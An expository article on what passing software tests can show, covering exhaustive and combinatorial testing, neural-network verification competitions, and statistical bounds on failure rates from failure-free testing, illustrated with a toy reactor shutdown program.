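# How much assurance software testing can give: exhaustive tests, operational profiles and the cases in between

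## What a passing test is evidence of

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what comes out. Companies and regulators rely on the results when they decide whether a system may fly an aircraft or shut down a reactor. A passed test is harder to interpret than a failed one, which shows that the system did something wrong on at least one input, unless the test itself was wrong. Strictly, a passed test shows only that the system did the right thing once, on one input, but people almost always run tests to learn how the system will behave on other occasions. Computer scientists have argued since the late 1960s about how far a test result carries over to those occasions.

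### A shutdown system and some vocabulary

Some systems act only when something else has gone wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. In a toy version invented here for illustration, a sensor reports the temperature in whole degrees, from 0 to 1,000, and the program must shut the reactor down whenever the reading is above 300. The program multiplies each reading by 100, stores the result in a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767, and compares it with 30,000. A reading of 327 becomes 32,700, so the reactor shuts down. A reading of 328 should become 32,800, but that is too large to store, so the number wraps round to −32,736. This is below the limit, so the program does not shut the reactor down.

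The *input space* of this program is everything it can receive, which is 1,001 possible readings. Of these, 700 are *demands*, readings on which it has to act. A *failure* occurs when a system does not do what people require of it, here when a demand does not lead to a shutdown. A *fault* is the defect that causes the failure, here the variable that is too small. The standard vocabulary, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), places an *error* between the fault and the failure, here the wrong number in memory. The fault is present from the first day but stays dormant until the program receives a reading of 328.

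Faults are slipperier than this makes them look. Programmers usually identify a fault by the change that cures it, and as Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, point out, endlessly many changes would cure the same failures. One programmer would enlarge the variable. Another would drop the multiplication, and a third would order a shutdown on any reading above 327 before doing any arithmetic. Which of these was "the" fault? Frankl and colleagues prefer to speak of the *failure set*, the inputs on which the program fails, because that has a clear definition. In the toy system it has 645 members, the readings from 328 to 955 and from 984 to 1,000. (Between 956 and 983 the number wraps far enough to land above the limit again, and the program works.)

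The definition is clear only if somebody or something can tell right results from wrong ones. Testers call this the *oracle*, and it can be a specification, a second program, a person, or a model that grades the output. Frankl and colleagues assume an oracle that notices every failure, but real oracles miss some. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993. It aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then overran the runway, and one pilot died. The software was designed to keep reverse thrust off unless both landing gears were under compression. It met that specification, so a tester using the specification as the oracle would have passed it. Avižienis and colleagues still count such a case as a failure, because the specification did not describe what the system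 was for.

*Dependability*, in their definition, is the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" makes evidence part of the property. The National Research Council committee therefore concluded that software is "guilty until proven innocent", meaning that a system does not count as dependable if nobody knows whether it is.

For a shutdown system the natural measure is the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that it fails on one demand drawn at random from its real use. Real use enters through the *operational profile*, which lists the inputs the system meets and gives each one, $t$, a probability $Q(t)$. The pfd is then the total probability of the failure set $F$:

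$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{t \in F} Q(t)$$

Suppose that temperatures in this reactor nearly always rise gradually, so that 999 demands in 1,000 arrive at readings between 301 and 327, and the other one is a sudden jump into the failure set. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then 0.001, although the program fails on 92% of the demands it could receive. In a reactor prone to sudden jumps, the same program would be close to useless. A pfd therefore applies only to a program in a particular use. The National Research Council committee gave the example of a protection system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, on the assumption that it receives no more than 10 demands a year. That is about one failure a century. At 100 demands a year it would be about one a decade, and the committee would have the operator withdraw or otherwise protect the system until somebody had re-examined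 the case for it.

### Why a bridge is easier to test

If a bridge holds under a 40-tonne lorry, an engineer learns something about how it would bear 39 or 41 tonnes, because its behaviour is continuous. Parnas (1985) explained this to non-programmers in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, essays he wrote on resigning from a panel that advised the US missile-defence programme. Within their operating range, he wrote, most traditional engineering products can be described by continuous functions, so a small change in input produces a correspondingly small change in output, with "no hidden surprises". Engineers can therefore combine the mathematics with a few tests that confirm the parts stay within that range, and so cover the cases in between.

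Systems with discrete states lack this property. Parnas argued that this did little harm before computers, because such systems had few states and engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has enormous numbers of states, but manufacturers build most of it from many copies of small circuits, and they can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has even more states than the non-repetitive parts of the hardware, and it seldom has such repetition. Parnas did not expect improvements in technology to remove this difference.

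*Predicting Computer Behavior* (Good, 1988) adds that engineers can't rely on safety factors in software as they do in other disciplines, because one changed bit can send a computer down a radically different path. A bridge that holds twice its rated load has a margin. A tester who applied the same reasoning to the toy system might try an extreme reading, say 970 degrees, and the program would pass because 970 happens to fall in the band where the number has wrapped back above the limit. That pass would be no evidence of how the program behaves at 400 degrees. Littlewood and Strigini observe more generally that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress.

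Neighbouring inputs often behave alike, as all the readings from 301 to 327 do here. Jackson's (2009) claim in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, an article based on the National Research Council study, that a successful test on one input "says nothing" about a similar but distinct one is therefore a little strong. But a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell where the behaviour changes. Twenty-seven passes in a row look the same whether the behaviour next changes at 328 or never changes again.

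### What Dijkstra's remark rules out

The best-known sentence on the subject is from *Notes on Structured Programming* by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970): program testing can be "used to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". People quote it as a standalone maxim, but Dijkstra presented it as a corollary of an argument that has conditions.

That argument concerned a computer at Dijkstra's university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ pairs of such integers. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that it is impossible to show convincingly that the multiplier is correct as long as one treats it as a black box.

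So Dijkstra's remark rules out one inference, that a system has no faults because it passed a sample of tests, when we know nothing about its internals. Good noted in a footnote that the remark is strictly speaking untrue, though "quite true" in the context in which Dijkstra made it. When the input space is small enough to test every input, passing every test does show the absence of failures.

Dijkstra also described a second way in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970). Someone who has studied a program's structure may be able to say that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". The toy system allows this because a reader of the code sees one multiplication and one comparison, and can work out that the behaviour changes at only four places on the scale. Eight tests, one on each side of each change, are therefore enough to decide all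 1,001 readings. Good expressed the same idea as a fraction, the number of behaviours that a set of tests decides divided by the number of possible behaviours. More testing raises the numerator one case at a time, unless additional analysis lets one test decide many cases.

The remark also doesn't rule out evidence that failures are *rare*, which is a weaker claim than that faults are absent. Dijkstra saw that a multiplier will perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but he demanded that all of them be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed. An operational profile supplies part of that knowledge, so a random sample can support a claim such as "this system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000". In the same 1970 essay, Dijkstra called random sampling "hopelessly inadequate" and held that a programmer has done a decent job only when the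 program is flawless. His objection is mostly about what to aim for, and someone who has to license a reactor may have good reason to settle for a small pfd with evidence behind it.

### Finding faults and supplying evidence

The National Research Council committee distinguished two uses of testing. The first is to help develop the software. Programmers rerun automatic tests after every change to catch what they have broken, and add a new test for each fault they find so that it cannot return unnoticed. They also run programs on huge numbers of random inputs ("fuzz testing"), which often reveals faults that other methods missed. The committee thought this work indispensable and explained its success with an idea from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, that the chief value of tests is to expose weaknesses in the methods and skills of the people who write the code. When a module keeps failing,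 a good team investigates how it came to write such a module. The committee even advised that software which fails many tests "should perhaps be abandoned".

The second purpose of testing is to supply evidence for a *dependability case*, a structured argument that a system has stated properties in a stated environment. Testing adds evidence even after a mathematical proof, because the proof's assumptions about hardware and surroundings may be false. For a radiotherapy machine, somebody should hold a dosimeter at the nozzle and check that the machine delivers the dose typed in.

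One test suite can serve both purposes, but success at the first is easy to mistake for success at the second. If programmers have changed the code until every test in a suite passes, the final clean run was inevitable, so it gives an outsider little information. Jackson remarks that a long list of repaired faults is evidence that there are more to find, though many programmers take it as a sign that fewer are left.

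The two jobs also call for different ways of choosing tests. In what Frankl and colleagues call *debug testing*, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures, such as extreme values or inputs that run untested parts of the code. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and waits for failures to occur.

In their simplest model, a program has a single group of failing inputs, which one change would repair. Let $q$ be the program's pfd and $d$ the chance that one debug test hits the group. If testers repair whatever they find, the expected pfd after $T$ tests is $q(1-d)^T$ with debug testing and $q(1-q)^T$ with operational testing, so debug testing does better whenever $d$ is larger than $q$. In the toy system, a debug tester who is equally likely to pick any of the 700 possible demands has $d = 0.92$. Two such tests reduce the expected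 pfd from 0.001 to about 0.000006, while two operational tests barely change it. With several groups of failing inputs, operational testing can do better, because debug testers may spend their time on failures that practically never occur in use.

The debug tester ends up with a better program but no estimate of how reliable it is. Only someone who already knew the failure set could have worked out that $d$ was 0.92. When tests aren't drawn from the operational profile, their success rate need not be related to the failure rate in use. Operational testing is a poor way to find this particular fault (1,000 tests would miss it about 37% of the time), but its results are evidence about the pfd, and a tester can calculate how strong that evidence is.

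Practitioners have disagreed about whether operational tests and formal methods can take the place of debug testing. The "Cleanroom" development method largely makes that replacement, and Boris Beizer, a writer on testing, accused it of leading to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 1998 and thought that neither side had established its case.

### Between proof and very little

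The National Research Council committee described two extremes of what a passing test suite can contribute to a dependability case. If testers can try a component on all possible inputs, testing becomes "tantamount to proof". At the other extreme, passing a large set of tests of the whole system is in itself little evidence of "the dependability of the system as a whole", even if the tests execute most of the code (high code coverage). Even the largest suites in ordinary use follow too few of the possible paths through a program to show that it is correct, and they are too small to support statistically the levels of confidence people usually want.

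If a program keeps data from earlier runs, an exhaustive test has to cover every possible sequence of inputs. The toy system has 1,001 inputs, but if it acted on the average of its last three readings there would be about a billion cases, and with ten readings about $10^{30}$. Any error in the oracle also carries over to an exhaustive test, so trying every input against the Warsaw specification would have confirmed the wrong behaviour.

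Most real test suites fall between these two cases, and for them the committee requires the developer to justify explicitly the link between the tests and the property claimed. A passing run is evidence of that property only to the extent that the justification holds. The justification can rest, for example, on known properties of the system's internals, as with the eight tests above, or on a statistical analysis based on the operational profile. It can also rest on past experience that a certain level of coverage has accompanied certain measured failure rates, though the committee wanted such experience carefully examined. For a standard suite that many experts know, their opinion may count. Following a demanding process does not justify the link. Some certification schemes imply that developers who follow the prescribed steps, with testing and code review as the only checks, can expect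 less than one failure in a billion hours, but the committee found "no scientific basis" for such claims.

The rule requires an argument but does not specify what would make one good enough. An appeal to the operational profile fails if the profile is wrong or the sample is too small, and an appeal to experience is only as good as the resemblance between the old systems and the new one. What does an argument from passed tests to a claimed property need, and how strong a claim can it then support?

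## When testing every case is possible

The most direct way to show by testing that a program has a property is to test every possible input. Jackson accepts that testers can do this for some small components, though not for whole systems. If every test passes, the result amounts to a proof, but like any proof it depends on premises, which the tests do not check.

### What an exhaustive test takes for granted

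One premise of exhaustive testing is that the oracle is correct, and the Warsaw specification was not. An engineer could check the toy system's 1,001 results by hand, but for 4 billion the oracle has to be a program. If that program shares a mistake with the one under test, both will produce the same wrong results and the test will report no failure.

The hardware, compiler and operating system must also be the same in use as in the tests. Suppose the shutdown system's programmer had declared the variable as an integer and left its width to the compiler, as C allows. It would probably be 32 bits wide on a desktop computer, and all 1,001 readings would pass, but the program would still fail at 328 on a small controller with 16-bit integers. The National Research Council committee wanted programmers to use only a subset of the language without such compiler-dependent behaviour.

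Hidden state can also make an exhaustive test miss a failure. If the program counts its readings since it was last switched on, and crashes when the counter overflows after 32,767, a tester who goes through the list once won't reach the crash. Timing can hide failures too. If the sensor can overwrite a reading while the program is still multiplying it, the same temperature may give a right result one time and a wrong one the next, so a single pass can't show that the program is always correct.

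These premises matter in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) traced about 70% of the failures it examined to faults that developers could hardly have revealed in-house. Of those faults, 78% needed some interaction with the environment, most often with the operating system or its resources. Only 18% of the failures came from particular combinations of inputs. Trying every input on the developer's machine would have been poorly suited to finding most of these faults. Exhaustive testing suits a controller with one sensor better, because much less in its environment can go wrong.

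### The arithmetic

A 32-bit number has $2^{32}$ possible values, about 4.3 billion. At a million tests a second, testing them all takes 72 minutes, so it's practical to check a routine that takes one such number, such as a square root, on every possible input.

Two 32-bit numbers can form $2^{64}$ pairs, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. At a billion tests a second, one machine would take about 585 years to test them all. With 585 such machines, the testing would take about a year, but adding a third 32-bit number would multiply the work by another 4.3 billion, to 2.5 trillion machine-years.

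Exhaustive testing is much further out of reach for language models. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a general lower bound. In the worst case, a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs needs a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs, because a single bad input could be any of those it has not tried.

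Stored data multiplies the number of test cases again. If a program with one 32-bit input also remembers the previous input, the time needed to test every case rises from 72 minutes to 585 years, even on a machine a thousand times faster.

A *finite-state machine* is a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. If the specification is a finite-state machine with $n$ states and the program is one with at most $m$, trying all input sequences of length $m \cdot n$ is enough to reveal any disagreement between them, according to *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021). When the two run side by side, they can be in at most $m \cdot n$ different pairs of states. The shortest route to a disagreement never visits the same pair twice, so any disagreement shows up within $m \cdot n$ inputs. With three possible inputs,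 a four-state specification and a program of at most five states, there are $3^{20}$ such sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

Better methods need far fewer sequences, but they still rely on an assumption about the program, such as the limit $m$, that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't check. One forgotten 32-bit variable can give a program billions of states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proposes more realistic assumptions about what may be wrong with a program, but leaves open how often faulty versions of real systems satisfy them.

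### Classes of inputs that behave alike

When the full space is too large, a tester can divide it into classes and try one member of each. This relies on what *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) calls the *uniformity hypothesis*, that the program behaves the same way throughout each class, so if one member passes, all of them would. The eight tests that were conclusive for the toy system relied on such classes, and a reader of the code could show that the classes were uniform. A tester with only the specification would choose the classes "up to 300" and "above 300", try 200 and 310, and pass the program.

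In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart worked out what would make a choice of tests conclusive. They defined two properties of a criterion, a rule that determines which sets of tests count as thorough. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) restate the definitions in their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A criterion is *reliable* if the program either passes all the test sets that satisfy it or fails all of them. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals the error.

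Suppose that a criterion has both properties and that a program passes one test set satisfying it but still contains an error. By validity, some satisfying set would reveal the error. By reliability, the program would then fail every satisfying set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction. The program therefore has no error. In theory, well-chosen tests can show the absence of errors, contrary to Dijkstra's maxim.

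It is hard to know that a criterion is both reliable and valid. For the toy system, "one reading on each side of 300" is valid, because 200 and 400 would reveal the fault, but it is not reliable, because 200 and 310 would not. "One reading between 301 and 327" is reliable because it always passes, and for the same reason it is not valid. Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties. If some satisfying set fails, the criterion is valid, and if none does, all the sets agree and it is reliable. Whether it has both depends on which faults the program contains, which the tester doesn't know before testing.

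Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion guarantees both properties for programs in general. A short argument makes this plausible. For any program $P$, we can write a second program that takes a number $k$, runs $P$ for $k$ steps, and outputs 1 if $P$ has finished by then and 0 otherwise. If the specification requires the output always to be 0, the second program is correct exactly when $P$ never finishes. A procedure that found a finite, conclusive test set for every program could therefore determine whether $P$ ever finishes, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

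Howden's result doesn't rule out studying one particular program and finding a conclusive test set for it, as with the eight readings. Goodenough and Gerhart thought this analysis worth doing anyway, because it also helps to check the design and the specification. The National Research Council committee similarly held that when testers merge many internal states into a few so that their tests can cover them all, somebody has to show that the merger is appropriate, and that this argument becomes part of the dependability case.

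### Everything up to a certain size

Lists, trees and texts can grow without limit, so nobody can test them all, but a tester can test every one up to some size. To draw conclusions about larger inputs, the tester must assume that a program that passes every test up to that size would also pass all larger ones. The 2008 paper on algebraic specifications calls this the *regularity hypothesis*. The *small-scope hypothesis* is a looser and better-known version. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) states it as the assumption that most interesting counterexamples need only a small scope, meaning a few objects of each kind.

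A routine that deletes an item from a list runs the same few lines of code for a list of three as for a list of three thousand, and its mistakes tend to occur at the ends or when the list becomes empty, so testing every short list should reveal most of them. Thresholds are the exception. If the programmer has reserved space for 256 items, every list of up to ten will pass, but the 257th item will still overwrite something.

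Testing every input up to a size limit proves the result for those inputs. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) gives the example of showing that no string up to a fixed depth has two different readings under a given grammar. Tools such as Korat and TestEra generate all inputs up to a bound, and *Growing a Test Corpus with Bonsai Fuzzing* (2021) describes this approach as effective for libraries of data structures. The same paper shows that the number of inputs can become too large to test even under tight bounds. For a compiler for ChocoPy, a cut-down version of Python, it counts at least about $10^{85}$ programs with at most one user-defined name, two statements to a block and two levels of nesting.

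The hypothesis has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. In the 2025 study, which generated tests to tell rival specifications apart, a scope of 3 was close to ideal on a benchmark of 196 problems. Larger scopes, up to 7, took more time and did not produce smaller test suites. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the study measured the size of the test suites and the time they took, not how many faults a small scope would miss.

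### All combinations of a few settings

Many programs have dozens of settings, which can be combined in too many ways to test them all. In 1999 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to examine how many of the settings a failure depends on. If a program fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, that is a 2-way interaction, and the other settings don't matter. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that in a NASA database application a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two values triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, gives figures of 65% for one factor and 96% for at most two in 15 years of recall data on medical devices. Browsers and server software had more complicated failures,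 but Kuhn had seen none that involved more than six variables.

If no failure depends on more than $t$ settings, it is enough for the tests to include every combination of values for every group of $t$ settings. With ten on/off switches and $t = 3$, there are 120 ways to choose three switches and eight ways to set each group, which makes 960 combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, so at least eight tests are needed. NIST's method covers all 960 with 13 tests, while testing every setting of all ten switches would take 1,024.

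The saving grows with the number of settings. For 34 switches there are 17 billion possible tests, but 33 tests cover all 3-way combinations and 85 cover all 4-way ones. The number of tests needed to cover all $t$-way combinations of $n$ settings with $v$ values each is roughly proportional to $v^t \log n$, so it grows slowly as settings are added but quickly as $t$ increases.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such a suite as "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing" when $t$ is large enough, and concedes that it guarantees nothing. The trouble is finding out what "large enough" is. Kuhn describes a case where NIST could check, because it already had 36,626 tests covering every combination of selected values for events in web browsers:

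| Combinations covered | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 702 | 27 |
| 3-way | 1,342 | 27 |
| 4-way | 1,818 | 72 |
| 5-way | 2,742 | 72 |
| 6-way | 4,227 | 72 |

The 4-way suite found all 72 failures with under 5% of the original tests, and Kuhn presents the case as a success. But a tester who moved from 2-way to 3-way tests, saw no new failures and stopped would have missed 45 of the 72. NIST knew that 4-way tests were enough only because it had the full set for comparison.

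Results with railway software have been mixed. Kuhn reports that students at the University of Texas at Dallas tested four packages of a subway control system and found 22 bugs, while the company's own tests had found seven. The students missed one of those seven. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), researchers planted faults in train-control programs, and 2-way, 3-way and 4-way tests found on average only 52%, 57% and 60% of them. Planted faults may not resemble real ones, and the researchers did not consider the result conclusive. They thought the tests might find more faults if they accounted for timing and the system's state, which a table of settings leaves out.

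Even where the rule holds, it describes failures that people have already found. Kuhn notes that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the faults that remain in a mature program tend to involve more factors than those counted in the published percentages.

The method also depends on the uniformity hypothesis. Most parameters can take a huge range of values, and the tester has to pick a few to stand for the rest. The toy system's fault involves only one factor, the temperature. If the tester picked the temperatures 200 and 310, the suite could cover every combination of settings in the control room and still miss the fault.

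### Neural networks

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses 45 small neural networks to advise aircraft when to turn. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. If each number has 32 bits, there are about $10^{48}$ possible inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues nevertheless determined whether some statements of the form "for every input within these limits, the output satisfies this condition" were true.

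They could do so because they examined the network's internal structure. Each of its 300 neurons computes a weighted sum and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are at zero, the network is a linear function, and linear arithmetic is enough to determine whether any input breaks the condition. There are up to $2^{300}$ such patterns, so instead of checking them one at a time, current tools calculate outer limits for the network's outputs over a whole block of inputs. If those limits meet the condition, the block needs no further checking. Otherwise the tool splits the problem and tries again. This amounts to dividing the inputs into classes and proving, for each class, the uniformity that a tester would have had to assume. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

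The original ACAS Xu runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The same networks are now one benchmark in an annual competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude to write the code, settled 3,108.

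A rate of 94% is weaker evidence of a nearly solved problem than it seems, because the participants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and a deliberately minimal tool, entered as a baseline, settled 46%. Most of the questions are also narrow. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the usual question for image classifiers is whether the label of one picture stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a tiny amount. The benchmark that covers a controller's entire state space uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

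Even the narrow questions can be hard to answer. Researchers trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and asked 10,000 such questions about each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the winning tool ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% for one network. The network with the best results classified 84% of its test pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that the answer was stable for 66%.

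Verification relies on premises similar to those of exhaustive testing. Verifiers are programs and have faults too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 955 times because of a late bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. This is why some benchmarks contain planted counterexamples. Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but the network runs in rounded arithmetic that varies slightly between machines, so a property proved by a very small margin may not hold for the running system.

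The competition's language benchmark is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. Its inputs are sentences that a larger model has already turned into lists of 30 numbers, and the proof does not cover the larger model. *BEAVER* (2025) deals with language models themselves by fixing the prompt. It explores possible responses and calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that the response has a given property. The bounds are sound whenever the user chooses to stop, and they account for improbable responses that random sampling rarely finds. But the guarantee covers only that prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that, to prove something about many prompts at once, a verifier needs a set of prompts with enough structure to describe by rules, so that it can reason about the rules instead of trying each prompt.

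## What tests without failures show statistically

When a program is too large for exhaustive testing or a complete proof, a tester can draw inputs at random from the operational profile, run the program on them and count the failures. If there are none, the program may well contain faults, but it probably doesn't fail often, and a short calculation estimates an upper limit on its failure rate.

### Passing n tests in a row

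If a program's pfd is $p$, it passes one randomly drawn test with probability $1-p$ and, if the tests are independent, $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For the toy shutdown system, whose pfd is 0.001, that probability is 90% for 100 tests, 37% for 1,000 and just under 1% for 4,603. So when a system passes 4,603 tests, either its pfd is below 0.001 or an event with less than a 1% chance has happened.

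In general, the tester chooses a small number $\alpha$, the acceptable risk of being misled, and rejects a pfd of $p$ or more at confidence $1-\alpha$ when

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.001$ this gives 2,995 tests at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. This leads to the *rule of three*: after $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% confidence bound on the pfd is about $3/n$. At 99% it is about $4.6/n$. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more tests, but a bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The formula doesn't include the size of the input space, so 4,603 tests are enough for 99% confidence whether the program has a thousand possible inputs or $10^{100}$.

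The 99% describes the test procedure, which passes a system with a pfd of 0.001 or worse at most 1% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system's pfd is below 0.001. If a supplier made only systems with a pfd of 0.001 or worse, the procedure would reject at least 99% of them, but every system that passed would still be that unreliable.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case in which a utility offered such a test to a nuclear regulator. The software had to shut down a reactor with a probability of failure on demand of no more than 0.001, a modest target because a simpler system without software backed it up. Both sides accepted the utility's simulator as representative of real demands, and they agreed that the software had to handle 5,000 simulated demands without failure.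 The test was separate from the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments.

### When a test fails

The discussions raised the question of what to do if the system failed one of the 5,000 demands. No regulator would license a system with a known fault, so the developers would have to repair it and test the repaired program. An obvious rule is to run the same test again from the beginning. Littlewood and Wright showed that this rule can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the demands passed before the failure. A system with a pfd of 0.001 passes a run of 4,603 demands about once in 100 attempts, so a supplier allowed unlimited attempts will eventually succeed without repairing anything. A failure early in the first run is also evidence that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard.

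Their alternative keeps a running total of tests and failures and gives the repairs no credit for lowering the pfd. To claim a pfd below 0.001 with 99% confidence, the system needs these totals:

| Failures so far | Total tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 5 | 13,104 |
| 9 | 18,778 |

The first number is 4,602 instead of 4,603 because Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian calculation, explained below. The repaired system must pass another 5,635 tests if the first failure comes on test 1,000, but only 2,033 more if it comes on the last test of the first run.

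Jackson cites this work as showing that about 5,000 tests are needed if they reveal no bugs, but "nearer to 20,000 subsequent tests without failure" if they reveal ten. The calculation gives about 20,100 for ten failures, but that total includes every test up to the tenth failure. If the ten failures were spread over the first 8,000 tests, about 12,000 more would be enough. Jackson's figure for subsequent tests is right only if all ten failures come near the start. Either way, the failures make the remaining test longer than it would have been without them, even though the programmers have repaired every fault they found.

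A running total has its own weakness, because a repair can make a program worse. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) pointed out that a bad repair can do any amount of damage, and that the record before the repair contains no information about that damage. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests it passes after the repair. This requires 4,603 new passes, even when the failure came late and the running total would require only 2,033. A regulator worried about both problems could require whichever number is larger.

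### The chance of passing the next tests

An operator is likely to ask whether the system will run for the next year without failing, which a confidence bound on the pfd doesn't directly answer. Littlewood and Wright warned that people tend to treat a system that has passed as if its pfd were 0.001, although the calculation leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is anywhere between 0.001 and 1.

Bayesian statistics deals with this by treating $p$ itself as uncertain. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what they believe about $p$ before testing, and updates it with the results. Suppose that the assessor has no information and considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After $n$ passes, the updated distribution has density $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. For a known $p$, the chance of passing the next $m$ tests is $(1-p)^m$, and averaging this over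 the distribution gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m \,(n+1)(1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With $m = n$ this is just over one half. A system that has passed 4,602 tests, and so has a pfd below 0.001 with 99% confidence, has only about an even chance of passing another 4,602. A protection system with the same test record that receives 10 demands a year has a 99.8% chance of completing one year without failure. But for 99% confidence that it will not fail in 40 years, or 400 demands, it would have to pass about 39,600 tests, roughly 99 times the number of demands.

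With a uniform prior, the Bayesian and classical calculations of the bound differ by exactly one test. Littlewood and Wright cite similar results by Miller and colleagues from 1992. The Bayesian result is easier to interpret because it is a probability about this system's pfd, but it depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives even odds that the program fails on more than half its demands, which is pessimistic for any competent developer's work. A more favourable prior, particularly one that allows for a program with no faults, improves the forecast but needs to be justified.

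### Continuous operation

An aircraft's flight-control software runs continuously, so engineers state its reliability as failures per hour. If the failure rate is a constant $\lambda$, the chance of running for $t$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the condition becomes $e^{-\lambda t} \le \alpha$. The usual requirement for the most critical functions of a civil airliner is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures an hour. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is about 525,000 years on one copy or 525 years on a thousand copies running in parallel.

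Littlewood and Strigini explain why the requirement is reasonable. Even at $10^{-9}$ an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of suffering such a failure, and each aircraft has many such systems. The same paper gives the Bayesian result for continuous operation. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a chance of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failing. The chance of surviving a further period as long as the test is again one half.

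Littlewood and Strigini also examined how far a favourable prior could help. In one of their examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the system has completed 1,000 failure-free hours. To be satisfied after this test, an assessor must have believed beforehand that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised this to 50%, so almost all of the assessor's confidence came from the prior.

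The most thorough case against measuring such rates is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA. It considers a system that is allowed a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. It starts with *life testing*, in which engineers run copies of a product until some of them fail. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000. A test that stopped at the first failure would also be a poor one. If it were set to reject a good system only 5% of the time, it would have a more than 50% chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often as allowed. To reduce that chance to about 1%, the testers would need to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

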